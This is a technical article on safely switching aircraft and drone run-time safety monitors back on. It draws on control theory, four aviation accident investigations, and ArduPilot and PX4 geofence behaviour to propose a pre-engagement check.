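At 20 metres a second, with one check a second and a turn radius of 100 metres, the zone must be 220 metres wide. This width assumes that the monitor will notice the drone soon after it enters the zone. If someone switches the monitor on when the drone is at the outer edge and heading straight out, the same turn will take it 100 metres into forbidden airspace. So a backup that works when the monitor has been on all along may fail when the monitor is switched back on.

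Returning to the safe set is also not always the best response. Hobbs and colleagues mention a method that tries to minimise the damage when a collision is inevitable. For a drone outside its geofence, the shortest way back might pass over a crowd, and landing where it is might be safer.

### When two limits conflict

A drone that is outside one limit may be unable to return without breaking another. Suppose our drone is 10 metres outside the fence, and a second drone is hovering directly ahead of it, 10 metres inside. The two must stay at least 15 metres apart and are now 20 metres apart, so the separation margin is 5 metres.

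With γ = 0.5, the geofence condition requires the drone to fly inward at 5 metres a second or more, but the separation condition limits its approach to the other drone to 2.5 metres a second. No command satisfies both conditions, however powerful the drone is.

Many filters have no way to choose between conflicting constraints. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) notes that earlier robotics work normally treated them as equally important. Arnström and Garofalo (2025), in *Prioritized Constraints in Optimization-Based Control*, rank them instead. Their software first finds all the commands that satisfy the most important constraint. Of these, it keeps the ones that violate the second constraint least, then does the same for the third, and so on. There is an answer as long as some command satisfies the first constraint.

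If separation comes first, the drone flies inward at 2.5 metres a second and slows as it nears the other drone. If the geofence comes first, it flies inward at 5 metres a second, slows as it nears the fence, and breaks the separation limit after about 1.4 seconds.

The same idea improves on the weighted slack variable described earlier. If the drone's top speed comes first, the geofence second and the pilot's commands last, a pilot who keeps commanding the drone outward can't keep it outside the geofence. The drone returns at 3 metres a second until it is 6 metres from the geofence, where it can satisfy the ordinary condition. Arnström and Garofalo resolved six levels of conflicting constraints in real time in a self-driving application, so the calculation can be fast enough for a vehicle.

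Some aircraft designs rank whole monitors by priority. Hobbs and colleagues describe one that deals with the most critical danger first, as a human pilot would, then the next. The aircraft might climb to avoid the ground and leave its geofence as a result. An integrated system could look for a manoeuvre that avoids the ground and stays inside the geofence, but it would cost more and take longer to develop. Separate monitors are easier to verify one at a time, though the part that chooses between them has to do more.

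Priorities also don't give the drone a way around an obstacle. If the two drones stay exactly in line, ours will stop about 5 metres outside the fence, because flying sideways would not immediately bring it closer to the permitted airspace. Molnar and colleagues note that most controllers of this kind respond to the present state without previewing the path ahead. A pilot or a path planner would have to fly the drone around the other one, and the monitor would have to allow this while the drone was still outside the fence.

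## Accidents in which a system came back in the wrong state

The recovery calculations above assume that a monitor comes back on with working sensors, current settings and all its functions. In four accidents, a system that had been off or out of contact came back without one of these. People or conventional software were flying, and the returning system was a radio controller, a console, a trim motor or a pair of computers. None of the four involved an RTA monitor around a learned controller. The accidents show in detail how a return can fail, but not how often, because nobody counts the uneventful returns.

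### A drone that obeyed an old switch setting

On 25 March 2025 a Phoenix Wings Orca, a 39 kg electric drone, was flying between a farm and a field beside a hospital in Coventry, England. Its crew was spread over several places, according to Britain's air accident investigation branch (AAIB, 2025). A remote pilot some miles away controlled the drone from a computer. A safety pilot at the hospital could use a handheld controller to take over the flying, end the flight in an emergency, or *disarm* the drone, which cut the power to its motors. The handheld controller worked only within radio range and line of sight, so it lost contact with the drone during part of each trip.

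The operator's procedure required both pilots to set their controllers to "disarm" after each landing and "arm" before each take-off, even if the safety pilot's controller was out of range. The pilots coordinated this by radio.

| Time (UTC) | What happened | Safety pilot's switch |
|---|---|---|
| 14:25:40 | The drone takes off from the hospital | Arm |
| 14:27:07 | It flies out of the safety controller's range | Arm |
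| 14:28:24 | It lands at the farm | Not recorded |
| 14:36:07 | It takes off for the hospital | Not recorded, probably disarm |
| 14:36:59 | It comes back into range, and its motors stop | Disarm |

The safety controller kept no record of its own, so nobody knows when the switch moved. The safety pilot said they did not touch it during the flight. The AAIB thinks it most likely that the pilot correctly chose "disarm" after the landing at the farm, and that the switch was still in that position when the drone took off again.

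The drone held its height of 60 metres for a moment, then stalled and fell into a public wood at up to 3,000 feet a minute (about 15 metres a second). Nobody was hurt.

The manufacturer had foreseen that a controller set to "disarm" might come into range of a flying drone, so it designed the drone to respond only after the signal had changed from "disarm" to "arm" and back. The drone should therefore have kept flying on first contact.

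Under this rule, the command is a movement of the switch rather than its position, which may be left over from an earlier flight. The drawback is that the switch can be in the "disarm" position while the drone is armed, and a pilot who then wants to stop the motors has to know to move it twice. That seems acceptable on the Orca, where the crew had a separate control for emergencies and were supposed to disarm only on the ground. It would be a poor rule for the emergency control itself. The rule also can't distinguish a deliberate movement from an accidental one.

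In November 2024 the manufacturer added a filter with a 200-millisecond delay to remove occasional glitches in the safety controller's signal. It did not then retest how a flying drone responds to a controller set to "disarm". When it ran that test after the accident, the filter caused the drone to disarm immediately.

The AAIB does not explain the mechanism. The filter may have passed on an old value while it waited, such as the "arm" from the previous flight, so that the first real "disarm" would have looked like a new movement of the switch. A rule that responds to changes compares each value with the previous one, and a filter placed in front of the rule can alter what the software counts as the previous value.

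The Orca also had a parachute, which should have opened automatically when the drone descended faster than 2,000 feet a minute. This was the part of the drone most like a run-time monitor, with a simple test and a fixed backup. But the parachute's triggers worked only while the drone was armed. This is reasonable on the ground, where people need to handle a disarmed drone safely, but in the air it meant that one signal both stopped the motors and disabled the parachute. The technical manual mentioned that disarming the drone disabled the triggers, but did not emphasize it, and the operator had not appreciated it.

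The parachute might not have worked fully anyway. The drone's manufacturer specified a minimum height of 60 metres, and the Orca would have been lower than that by the time it was falling fast enough. The parachute's maker specified a minimum of 40 metres.

Only the safety pilot could have seen the problem in advance, by looking at the switch. The drone had no contact with that controller until it disarmed, so it could not have warned the remote pilot. The crew's checklist also didn't require one pilot to ask for the setting and the other to confirm it. Doing this before take-off would probably have caught the mistake.

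*Drone FEEDBACK Edition 15*, from the British confidential reporting programme CHIRP, recommends checking the settings just before taking control if the controller has switches that are easy to knock. On this flight the safety controller connected automatically 52 seconds after take-off, so the pilot would have had to check before then. CHIRP also calls the parachute logic a coding error that quality control should have found.

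The manufacturer corrected the filter and was considering software that would block manual disarming in flight. This would be safer, but the software would need a reliable way to detect whether the drone is flying, which Watchkeeper's software lacked.

### A camera setting that shut off the fuel

On 25 April 2006 a Predator B drone was patrolling the Arizona border for US Customs and Border Protection when its engine stopped because the pilot had changed consoles. The NTSB's *Brief of Accident* (2007) describes a control room with two almost identical consoles. The pilot normally flew from the first, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the second. Either could fly the drone, and one lever had a different function depending on the console's role:

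| Lever position | On the console flying the drone | On the camera console |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Fuel valve open | Camera iris opens |
| Middle | Fuel valve closed, so the engine stops | Iris locked |
| Back | Propeller blades turn edge-on to the wind | Iris closes |

Camera operators usually left the lever in the middle. That setting suited the camera, but it would command the engine to stop if control passed to the second console.

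That night the first console's screen froze, and at 03:32:57 the pilot transferred control to the second. Four seconds later an engine-out warning appeared. Two minutes after that, the control room lost all data from the drone. It crashed near Nogales at about 03:50, within 100 yards of a house, but hurt nobody.

The checklist for a frozen console required the pilot to match the levers before the transfer and to have a pilot in each seat. The pilot was in a hurry and did not use it. Most of the pilot's drone experience, 519 hours, was on the older Predator A, which has no lever to match. The training records showed no specific training in switching consoles, and the instructor who was supposed to supervise the pilot was not in the room. Consoles also froze often, with 16 cases recorded since the previous December.

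According to the NTSB, the crew had little help diagnosing the problem. The second console's upper display did not normally show engine data, because camera operators don't need it. The lower display showed several warnings without ranking them. A warning tone sounded, but the system used the same tone for every fault, and a technician thought it meant the loss of a satellite link. The pilot saw the drone losing height and suspected that the second console had frozen too.

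In fact it was working. The NTSB believes the pilot should have been able to diagnose the problem quickly, move the lever forward and restart the engine. Instead, the crew cut the radio link to trigger the drone's lost-link procedure, in which it climbs to a preset height and flies a preset route until contact resumes.

This procedure resembles a run-time monitor's backup manoeuvre. Here it started in a state it could not handle, because the drone could not climb with its engine off. To save its battery, the drone had also shut down other equipment, including the satellite link equipment that its automatic ignition needed. The drone glided below the control room's line of sight, and the crew could not regain contact.

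In July 2004, the engine of a similar drone operated by the US Coast Guard had also stopped after its crew switched operating positions, but that crew restarted it. After the Nogales crash, designers proposed blocking a transfer while the levers on the two consoles were in different positions. This would have caught the mistake if the system could still read the levers on a frozen console. Comparing the new console's lever with the position of the drone's fuel valve might be more reliable.

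The Orca's rule would also have kept the engine running, because the drone would have ignored the second console's lever until somebody moved it, leaving the fuel valve open. But the lever would then have been in the "stop" position while the engine ran, which could confuse the pilot later.

The Nogales crash is only partly comparable to re-engagement, since nobody had switched off a protection. But stale settings could affect a monitor in the same way. When a second console takes over, it might send the aircraft an old geofence, or an "off" setting for the monitor from an earlier test. The Have Leash crew would have had to enter new geofences in flight, giving them many chances to leave an old one behind.

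### Electric trim restored with a faulty sensor

Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX 8, crashed six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa on 10 March 2019, killing all 157 people on board. The crew had disabled an automatic function for a good reason, then re-enabled it while that reason still applied.

The function, called MCAS, moved the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail, to lower the nose when a sensor showed a high angle of attack. Pilots could move the stabiliser with the same electric motor, using switches on their control wheels. This is called *trimming*, and it relieves the force they need to hold on the controls. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) gives this sequence, in which a lower stabiliser number means more nose-down trim:

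| Time (UTC) | What happened |
|---|---|
| 05:38:44 | The left angle-of-attack sensor goes wrong, and soon reads 74.5 degrees while the right one reads about 15 |
| 05:40:00 | MCAS acts for 9 seconds and moves the stabiliser from 4.6 units to 2.1 |
| 05:40:14 | The captain trims nose-up for 2 seconds, to 2.3 units |
| 05:40:22 | MCAS acts again; the captain trims nose-up for 9 seconds, which interrupts it and returns the stabiliser to 2.3 |
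| About 05:40:38 | The crew cut off electric trim |
| 05:40:43 | MCAS commands more nose-down trim, but the stabiliser does not move |
| 05:41:56 | The first officer tries to trim by hand and reports that it isn't working |
| 05:43:04 | The captain says that the pitch is not enough, then "Put them up"; the voice recorder picks up a click like that of the cutout switches |
| 05:43:11 | The flight recorder registers two short nose-up trim commands from the pilots |
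| 05:43:21 | MCAS acts for 5 seconds and moves the stabiliser from 2.3 units to 1.0 |
| 05:43:44 | The recordings end |

The crew had restored electric trim by 05:43:11, about two and a half minutes after cutting it off. The click alone would be weak evidence of this, but the flight recorder registered two trim commands from the pilots at that time, and it registers such commands only when both cutout switches are in their normal position.

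They had a strong reason to want it back, because while it was off they had to pull on the control column with an average force of 94 pounds. The aircraft was flying faster than its limit of 340 knots. In its comments on the final report, BEA, the French accident investigation bureau, argues that the high speed and poor trim made the forces on both the column and the manual trim wheel unmanageable.

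However, the crew could not restore their own electric trim without also restoring MCAS. The Bureau's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) explains that either cutout switch disconnected both the pilots' trim switches and the automatic trim from the motor. The left sensor still read about 50 degrees higher than the right one, so MCAS acted again ten seconds after the pilots' recorded trim commands. Within a few seconds the nose dropped from slightly above the horizon to almost 8 degrees below it, and the pilots could not pull it back up.

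The crew had some information about the fault. They reviewed an anti-ice caution less than half a minute before they restored the motor, and both said "left alpha vane", a name for the faulty sensor. The caution concerned the sensor's heating, not MCAS. After an earlier 737 MAX accident, Boeing had issued a bulletin about unwanted nose-down trim, and regulators had warned that a faulty sensor could cause it repeatedly. BEA notes that the airline distributed this information electronically, without a way to ensure that pilots had read and understood it.

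Comparing the two sensors would have shown that restoring MCAS was unsafe. A check based only on the left sensor would have been worse than no check, because that sensor's reading made lowering the nose look like the right response. The input manager in ASTM's RTA design is meant to catch such a disagreement between sensors.

Restoring the motor could have helped if the pilots had trimmed nose-up for longer. Their trim commands interrupted MCAS, which waited about five seconds after the last command each time before acting again. Earlier, nine seconds of nose-up trim had moved the stabiliser by about 1.9 units. At that rate, the stabiliser would have taken about 11 seconds to return from 2.3 units to 4.6, its position before MCAS first acted. The crew could then have cut off the motor again. However, this calculation is much easier in hindsight than it would have been for two exhausted pilots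 with several warnings sounding.

BEA criticises the crew for trimming too little and leaving the thrust too high, and objects that the final report names only MCAS as the probable cause. It does not discuss the decision to restore electric trim. Both sides make valid points about the earlier part of the flight, but MCAS would not have lowered the nose again if the cutout switches had stayed off.

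Of the four accidents, Flight 302 most resembles re-engaging a run-time monitor. The crew disabled MCAS, an automatic protection that could override the pilot, because it was doing harm, and it resumed the same harmful action when it came back on. Unlike a well-designed RTA monitor, MCAS relied on one unchecked sensor. The Lufthansa A321 incident showed that comparing sensors is not always enough, but its crew left the protection off for the rest of the flight.

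### Circuit breakers on an A320

On 28 December 2014, AirAsia flight 8501, an Airbus A320, crashed on its way from Surabaya to Singapore, killing all 162 people on board. The accident began with a fault in the system that limits how far the rudder can move at high speed. Flying's *AirAsia QZ8501 Crash* attributes the fault to a cracked solder joint and reports that it had occurred 23 times in the previous year. The fault alone probably would not have caused a crash.

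Two flight augmentation computers managed the rudder functions. The Jakarta Post (2015) lists warnings about the limiter at 06:01, 06:09, 06:13 and 06:15 local time. The approved response was to reset the two computers one after the other with switches on the overhead panel.

After the fourth warning, the crew instead pulled and reset the circuit breaker for each computer in turn, according to a summary reprinted by Radschool, an Australian air force association. Three days earlier, the captain had seen an engineer do this on the ground for the same fault. AIN's *Faulty Rudder Control, Pilots' Response Led to AirAsia Crash* (2015) supports this account, reporting that the flight recorder showed a breaker reset and an electrical interruption. The Christian Science Monitor's *AirAsia crash investigation* adds that the captain would have had to leave the seat to reach the breaker.

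Neither computer returned to normal operation, probably because a breaker only restores power, and a computer that loses power in flight keeps its functions disengaged until the crew use the overhead switch. On the ground, an engineer has time to finish the reset and test the computer before anyone depends on it.

The crew got a fault message for the first computer, then another for both. According to KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, the autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the flight controls changed from "Normal Law" to "Alternate Law" (quoted in Aviation Today, 2015). Alternate Law lacks several of the usual protections. Unlike the Lufthansa crew, who had chosen a similar mode, the AirAsia crew lost these protections unintentionally and then needed them.

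The rudder moved 2 degrees to the left and the aircraft began to roll. *Flying* reports that nobody moved the control stick for nine seconds. The crew's later actions led to a stall they could not recover from, and the stall warning sounded until the recording ended. KNKT treated these actions as part of the cause, which is reasonable because pilots can fly an A320 in Alternate Law. But the crew suddenly had to take manual control of an aircraft that was already rolling and had less protection than usual.

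The crew could have stopped after the message about the first computer. If they had confirmed that this computer was working again before they touched the second, they would have kept one working computer and could have tried the approved reset. The same check would suit a monitor with two redundant computers.

The comparison with RTA is otherwise loose. When the flight augmentation computers came back, they did not take control from the pilots, and the danger came from functions that stayed off. A run-time monitor could fail similarly if its computer had power and its panel showed "on", but the monitor had not yet reconnected to its sensors or the selector switch.

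### Three kinds of bad return

The accidents involve three problems. A *stale switch position* is a setting from an earlier task that takes effect when a controller reconnects or takes over. A *persisting trigger* is a fault or condition that made the system act before and makes it act again. In an *incomplete restoration*, some functions remain unavailable after power returns.

| Accident | Problem at the return | Was the aircraft breaking a limit just before? | Check that would probably have caught it |
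|---|---|---|---|
| Orca | Stale switch position | No | The safety pilot reads out the switch setting before contact |
| Predator B | Stale switch position | Apparently not | The system compares the new lever with the fuel valve |
| Ethiopian 302 | Persisting trigger | Yes, it was flying too fast | The system compares the two angle-of-attack sensors |
| AirAsia 8501 | Incomplete restoration | Apparently not | The crew confirm that the first computer works before resetting the second |

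These problems can occur together. When MCAS came back on during Flight 302, the stabiliser was also far from where it had been before MCAS first acted, so MCAS needed only five more seconds to make the aircraft uncontrollable.

An alert like the one proposed for Have Leash, which responds only when a limit is broken, would probably have stayed silent before three of these returns, because the aircraft was flying normally until the system came back. On flight 302, an overspeed warning had already been sounding for almost two minutes, but it gave the crew no information about the sensor. Even the stronger test of whether the aircraft is in the safe set is reliable only if the sensors are right and the monitor and its backup will work. A re-engagement check based only on the aircraft's position and speed would therefore miss all three kinds of problem.

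## Designing the check before a monitor is switched back on

A check that tests both the monitor and the aircraft before the monitor is switched back on could have the six steps below. They combine practices from several aircraft and drone systems and are not a published standard.

1. Are the sensor data recent, plausible and consistent with each other? If not, refuse to engage and name the faulty data.
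2. Do the monitor's geofence, limits and other settings match what the operator sees, and do the switches agree with them? If not, refuse until somebody corrects the mismatch.
3. Can the monitor calculate a command, and can the backup controller carry it out? If not, refuse and report a failure.
4. Is the aircraft breaking a limit now? If so, it needs to recover.
5. Will the aircraft still be in the safe set by the time the monitor can act? If not, it needs to recover.
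6. What would the monitor command first? If it would leave the aircraft's course alone, engage. Otherwise, show the operator the manoeuvre first.

The check covers the data and settings first because the later steps rely on them. For example, calculating the exact distance to the fence is useless if the system still has the fence from last week's test site loaded.

Step 4 lets the operator know which problem they have, even though an aircraft that is breaking a limit would also fail step 5. A drone flying too fast toward the fence has to brake, while one hovering outside it has to fly back.

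### Can the monitor do its job?

Old data can look normal. If a drone flies at 20 metres a second, a position that is one second old is wrong by 20 metres. *Design and Testing of an Approach to Automated In-Flight Safety Risk Management*, by Ancel, Young and colleagues, describes how NASA's drone guarded against this. If a message did not arrive on time, the part of the risk calculation that needed it reported missing data, to show that it could no longer give a valid recommendation.

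The open-source autopilot ArduPilot responds more drastically to missing altitude data. According to ArduPilot's *Fences*, a drone that can't determine its altitude in flight treats the altitude fence as breached. This is cautious when the fence is already on, but during re-engagement it could start a recovery when the drone has broken no limit. A check should therefore distinguish "altitude unknown" from "too high".

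Fresh data can also be wrong. In their tutorial, Hobbs and colleagues recommend "reasonableness checks", which reject values outside a plausible range. Such a check could have rejected the 74.5-degree angle of attack from the faulty sensor on Ethiopian 302, but not the 4.5 degrees from the frozen sensors on the Lufthansa A321. To reject the frozen readings, the software would have to detect that they stayed the same while the aircraft manoeuvred.

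Conflicts between settings can be hard to spot from a single screen. PX4, another open-source autopilot, lets operators choose flight termination as the response when a drone crosses its geofence. But PX4's *Safety (Failsafe) Configuration* explains that a second setting blocks flight termination by default, so changing only the first setting will not produce the chosen action. A re-engagement check should therefore report what the monitor will actually do.

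An old geofence is worse than a missing one if the monitor can fly the aircraft. According to ArduPilot's *GeoFencing*, an ArduPilot aeroplane returning to its fence after a breach heads for the fence's centre by default. If the fence is left over from another airfield, the aeroplane could head for a point too far away to reach. The check could prevent this by comparing the identifier of the monitor's geofence with that of the geofence on the operator's map. It should also require a fresh movement of the switch, as the Orca's designers intended, so that an old switch position can't count as a command.

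A monitor that is sending data may still be unable to protect anything. NASA's geofence monitor, Safeguard, sent five packets a second in normal operation. In configuration mode it sent one a second, with navigation data but no geofence calculation. A check that tested only for a live signal would have passed Safeguard in either mode. PX4 has a protection that sends a drone home when its battery can only just cover the return flight. According to PX4, this protection never activates if it has no estimate of the remaining flight time, and the operator gets no warning.

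The third step should therefore require a recent, complete result from the monitor. A stronger test would give the monitor an invented case, such as a fence one metre ahead, and confirm that it outputs a command to intervene. This is safe only if the command can't reach the aircraft and the software removes the invented data afterwards. For NASA's drone, Ancel and colleagues let testers overwrite Safeguard's values only in simulation.

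### Interlocks

Some conditions should block engagement even if the monitor is healthy. Engineers do this with *interlocks*, which keep two states from occurring together. Hobbs and colleagues give the example of a lift that can't move while its doors are open. They suggest that designers may need a combination of system modes, simple if-then rules and flight dynamics to handle these conditions in an RTA system. The requirements for Auto GCAS include several interlocks, such as one that prevents a recovery from starting when the angle of attack is already excessive.

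An interlock monitor, the part of the software that tracks states that must not occur together, could have prevented the unexpected descent in NASA's flight F097. It would have kept the relay open while there was a landing command the pilot had not yet seen. When the pilot tried to reconnect the monitors, the software would have shown the pending command and waited.

The FAA's *FAR Part 25 Sec. 25.1329* (1978) required "positive interlocks and sequencing of engagement" for autopilots that exchanged signals with certain other equipment. Similarly, a run-time monitor should receive valid data, load its settings and complete a calculation before anyone connects it to the controls.

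### What autopilot rules require at engagement

The current American rule for large aeroplanes no longer contains that phrase, but it limits how much an autopilot may disturb the flight when a pilot switches it on. *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, in the online edition of the federal regulations (eCFR), allows engagement to cause no more than a "minor transient", which is an unexpected disturbance that doesn't significantly reduce safety margins and that the crew can easily handle.

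A run-time monitor could often meet the autopilot rule if the aircraft were well inside the safe set, because the monitor wouldn't need to intervene. If the aircraft were outside the safe set, the monitor might have to make it brake hard or turn steeply at once. A designer who applied the rule to monitors would therefore have to prevent engagement in such states or use a gentler recovery. The rule covers only autopilots and related systems on large aeroplanes, so it doesn't require either on drones.

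The FAA's *Approval of Flight Guidance Systems* (2014), which describes an acceptable way to comply with the rule, comes closer to addressing re-engagement. The FAA asks designers to consider that a pilot may try to engage the autopilot outside the normal flight envelope. The autopilot doesn't have to recover the aircraft from there unless that is part of its intended function. The FAA does not specify whether the system should block engagement there.

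The same guidance covers cases where engaging the autopilot would start a large manoeuvre. Airliners have a flight director, a display that shows pilots how to steer. If it already shows a large change when the pilot engages the autopilot, the designer has to decide whether the autopilot should follow it or start in a basic mode, and consider whether the pilot might be confused. The FAA also wants the interface to show clearly when the pilot's own commands conflict, such as when the pilot selects a climb but the target altitude is below the aircraft.

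Step 6 applies this to a monitor. Before engagement, the interface could show "will brake and stop 20 metres outside the fence" or "will land here". A filtering monitor is harder to preview because its output depends on the primary controller's command. The interface could show the output for the controller's current command and warn that it may change.

### The aircraft moves while the operator decides

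The drone from the earlier examples flies straight at a fence at 20 metres a second and needs 50 metres to stop. The interface checks the drone's position when it is 60 metres from the fence and shows that the monitor is ready. The operator presses the button two seconds later, when the drone has flown another 40 metres and is 20 metres from the fence. Even if the monitor brakes immediately, the drone will stop 30 metres past the fence.

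The check gave the right answer for a position the drone had already left. To allow for two seconds of thought, it should have required

50 + 20 × 2 = 90 metres

or the monitor should have repeated the test when the operator pressed the button.

A remote pilot needs more room because it takes time for the position to reach the screen and for the command to reach the drone. The monitor and motors also need time to react. The table uses an assumed half second for each of these delays.

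| Source of delay | Extra distance at 20 m/s | Total distance needed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 m | 50 m |
| The operator takes 2 s to press the button | 40 m | 90 m |
| The position takes 0.5 s to reach the screen | 10 m | 100 m |
| The command takes 0.5 s to reach the drone | 10 m | 110 m |
| The monitor and motors take 0.5 s to start braking | 10 m | 120 m |

Even 120 metres is enough only if the drone doesn't speed up. Suppose it accelerates by 2 metres a second every second while the operator thinks. After two seconds it has covered 44 metres and is flying at 24 metres a second, so it needs another 72 metres to stop. Those distances alone total 116 metres, compared with 90 at constant speed. While the monitor is off, nothing prevents the primary controller from speeding the drone up like this.

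The operator may also take longer than two seconds, so a "ready" light should expire. If the last reported position is 150 metres from the fence, the drone needs 50 metres to stop and travels another 30 during the three half-second delays. That leaves 70 metres, or 3.5 seconds, for the operator to respond. The interface could count down from 3.5 seconds and turn the light off at zero.

Repeating the check on the drone removes the need to guess how quickly the operator will respond. The onboard check needs to allow only for braking and the monitor's own reaction, which together take 60 metres. But it can only detect that the drone has come too close. If the operator presses the button when the drone is 20 metres from the fence, the software still needs a way to respond. The early check makes such cases less likely, and the repeated check detects those that still occur.

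PX4 already repeats one check in this way. After the operator changes a geofence setting, the software waits until the operator activates mission mode to recheck a mission that is already on board, even if the drone is flying that mission.

If a large margin makes the check refuse repeatedly, the operator may leave the monitor off. The check should therefore use the drone's speed towards the fence rather than its top speed. At 5 metres a second, the same drone travels 17.5 metres during the delays and about 3 metres while stopping, or just over 20 metres in total.

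If the drone can hover, it is usually simplest to stop it before the check. The delays then hardly matter, except that the drone may drift in the wind during them. A fixed-wing aircraft can instead fly a holding circle that stays clear of the fence.

### What open-source drones do outside the fence

ArduPilot lets pilots assign a switch on the handheld controller to turn all configured geofences on or off. The ArduPilot manual describes no check of the drone's position before the switch takes effect. Being outside a fence counts as a breach, so a pilot who turns the fences on while the drone is outside them should expect an immediate response, which may be an automatic return or only a report.

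On an ArduPilot aeroplane, the default settings prevent the pilot from interrupting that return by changing flight modes until the aeroplane is back inside its fence. The software also ignores small steering corrections from the pilot, so that the commands that took the aeroplane out don't prevent it from coming back. During the return, the software records further breaches but does not act on them. An aeroplane coming back through the side of its fence could therefore drop below its minimum altitude without triggering another response.

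The lock worries some users. In *Flightmode Change After Geofence Breach*, an exchange on ArduPilot's forum, the owner of an experimental aircraft feared that it might cross the fence, ignore the pilot and fail to return. The reply was that the lock exists for regulatory compliance. Both positions are reasonable, since the lock protects people outside the fence when the pilot makes a mistake but can also stop the pilot from correcting a software error.

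When an operator changes the geofence during flight, PX4 rejects any new fence that the drone would immediately breach, according to PX4's *Geofence*. This re-engagement check prevents a new fence from suddenly ending the flight, but it seems to test only whether the drone is inside the fence. A fast drone just inside the new boundary could pass the check and then cross the boundary a second later.

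Version 2.0 of PX4 adds a second boundary, the *contingency geofence*, inside the first. It can make the drone hold its position before reaching the outer fence, where the response may be much more severe. PX4 recommends separating the two by at least the drone's stopping distance, plus room for wind, position errors and delays.

The software doesn't refuse a plan that puts the drone outside this inner boundary. If the drone is already outside when the operator uploads the plan or changes a setting, the software immediately stops it in the air. This response is mild enough that the software can usually start it without asking the operator. Ending the flight is more serious, so the software should refuse the change or ask first.

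An operator can take over after the inner fence has stopped the drone. According to PX4, the response triggers again the next time the drone breaches the boundary, which suggests that it does not trigger again until the drone has gone back inside. A user asked in *Clarification on the exact workings of the Geofence* whether PX4's ordinary fence works this way too, but got no confirmation. If it does, an operator could see that the fence is on while the drone flies outside it without triggering any further response.

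According to *Inclusion and Exclusion Fences*, ArduPilot's multirotor software sets up another fence 20 metres further out after each breach, so a pilot who overrides the first response is still stopped from flying much further away. If a drone is already outside its fence when the monitor is switched back on, the monitor could similarly set a temporary limit just beyond the drone's present position.

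### Alert, refuse or recover?

Designers have at least four ways to respond when the aircraft fails the check.

| Response | Main advantage | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Alert the operator, but allow engagement | The operator can use information the software lacks | A busy operator ignores the alert |
| Refuse to engage | The monitor can't make a sudden or harmful manoeuvre | The aircraft stays unprotected |
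| Recover first, then engage | The monitor starts in a state its designers planned for | The recovery takes time and may itself be unsafe |
| Engage some limits and leave others off | The aircraft gets part of its protection back immediately | The operator thinks all the limits are active |

The alert proposed for Have Leash is an example of the first response. It suits a test aircraft with a safety pilot, who can see the other aircraft and take over. It's less suitable for a remote pilot looking at a map that may be out of date.

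Refusal works well on the ground because the drone stays where it is. PX4, for example, does not let operators arm a drone that is outside the contingency geofence unless they have turned off the fence's response. In the air, a refusal doesn't stop the aircraft, so it needs to come with an instruction, such as "brake now" or "fly 40 metres south".

Sabanto makes self-driving equipment for farms. If a vehicle is outside its geofence with its autonomy switched on, Sabanto's *Warning* tells the operator to switch the autonomy off and drive the vehicle back by hand before resuming. The operator has to bring it inside the fence by twice the width of its implement, such as a mower. A vehicle only just inside would be close to another breach. Although most aircraft can't wait safely outside a geofence as a farm vehicle can, they also need a margin before the monitor takes over.

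The fourth response, partial engagement, is useful when the limits don't depend on each other. Suppose a drone is 10 metres outside its fence but at a safe height and clear of other aircraft. The monitor could enforce the height and separation limits immediately and add the fence once the drone is well inside. ArduPilot can treat its altitude and horizontal fences separately, but the pilot's switch enables them all at once. A display for partial engagement would have to list each limit, because a single "on" light would mislead the operator.

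### Doesn't refusal remove protection when the aircraft needs it most?

The main objection to a check that can refuse to switch the monitor back on is that refusing can make a breach worse, and for some aircraft this is correct. In the earlier example, the monitor began to brake 30 metres from the fence, at 20 metres a second, and the drone stopped 20 metres outside. If the check refuses and the pilot takes three seconds to start braking, the drone stops 80 metres outside, four times as far.

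However, on Ethiopian 302, letting the function re-engage was much worse than refusing would have been, because the function acted on data from a faulty sensor. That case fails a different step of the check from the drone's monitor, which has good data and a useful first action but starts too late.

If step 1, 2 or 3 fails, the software should therefore normally refuse to switch the monitor back on, because nobody can rely on what the monitor will do. A failure in step 4 or 5 should normally lead to recovery. The software could offer the operator a specific manoeuvre, and start it without waiting if there is no time to ask and the manoeuvre is mild. Braking to a hover would often qualify, but landing would qualify only if the software had confirmed that the ground below was clear.

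Designers can also make recovery available separately from continuous protection. Hobbs and colleagues report that the requirements for Auto GCAS let the pilot start a recovery manually. A drone could have a similar "stop" or "return" button that works even while the monitor will not engage. The pilot could then get help immediately, and the monitor would come on once the aircraft was back in a state the monitor could handle.

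The hardest case is when the pilot is overloaded or can't respond, because a message asking them to fly back may achieve nothing. The check should then pass control to a backup manoeuvre that relies as little as possible on the suspect data. For example, if the satellite position is unreliable, a drone may still be able to level itself and hold its height. Some situations have no good response, and designers should identify these before flight rather than leave them to the check.

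### Should the interface or the monitor run the check?

The Have Leash team chose to put the check in the interface, which can warn the operator early but may have an outdated copy of the aircraft's position or geofence.

If the monitor runs the check itself, a command to switch it back on can't bypass the check, whichever console or controller sends it. But the monitor can't detect what the operator intended, so if someone has loaded the wrong geofence, the drone may still pass the check.

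With a check in both places, engagement could work like this:

1. The disabled monitor keeps calculating and sends its result to the interface.
2. The interface compares the monitor's settings with its own and shows the operator whether the monitor is ready and what it would do first.
3. When the operator presses the button, the interface sends the command together with an identifier for the geofence and the manoeuvre on the screen.
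4. The monitor repeats the check. It engages only if the result and the settings still match.
5. The interface shows "on" only after the monitor confirms that it has engaged.

Using both checks catches errors that either could miss alone. If the operator approved switching on a monitor when it would have done nothing, but the drone has since moved and the monitor would now land it, step 4 keeps the monitor off. If both checks use the same position sensor, an error in that sensor can affect both, so a second sensor is still valuable.

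If a disabled monitor keeps calculating, the check also takes less work to add. For a similar reason, Mackay made a small change to *Copter*, ArduPilot's multirotor software, so that it tested the fence even while the motors were disarmed. The checks before take-off could then find an existing breach.

The pilot must also be able to tell when a monitor has failed to engage. The FAA wants such failures to be apparent for autopilot modes, and notes that a change in the mode display may not be clear or compelling enough, especially when the crew are busy. A monitor that stays off without alerting the operator would be particularly dangerous, because the operator has just pressed "on" and has good reason to think it worked.

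### Keeping the "off" state visible

A switch's position doesn't prove that a monitor is on or off. According to the eCFR, American rules don't accept switch position as an indication of an autopilot's mode. They also require an audible and a visual warning when the autopilot disengages, and the audible warning must be distinct from every other cockpit warning.

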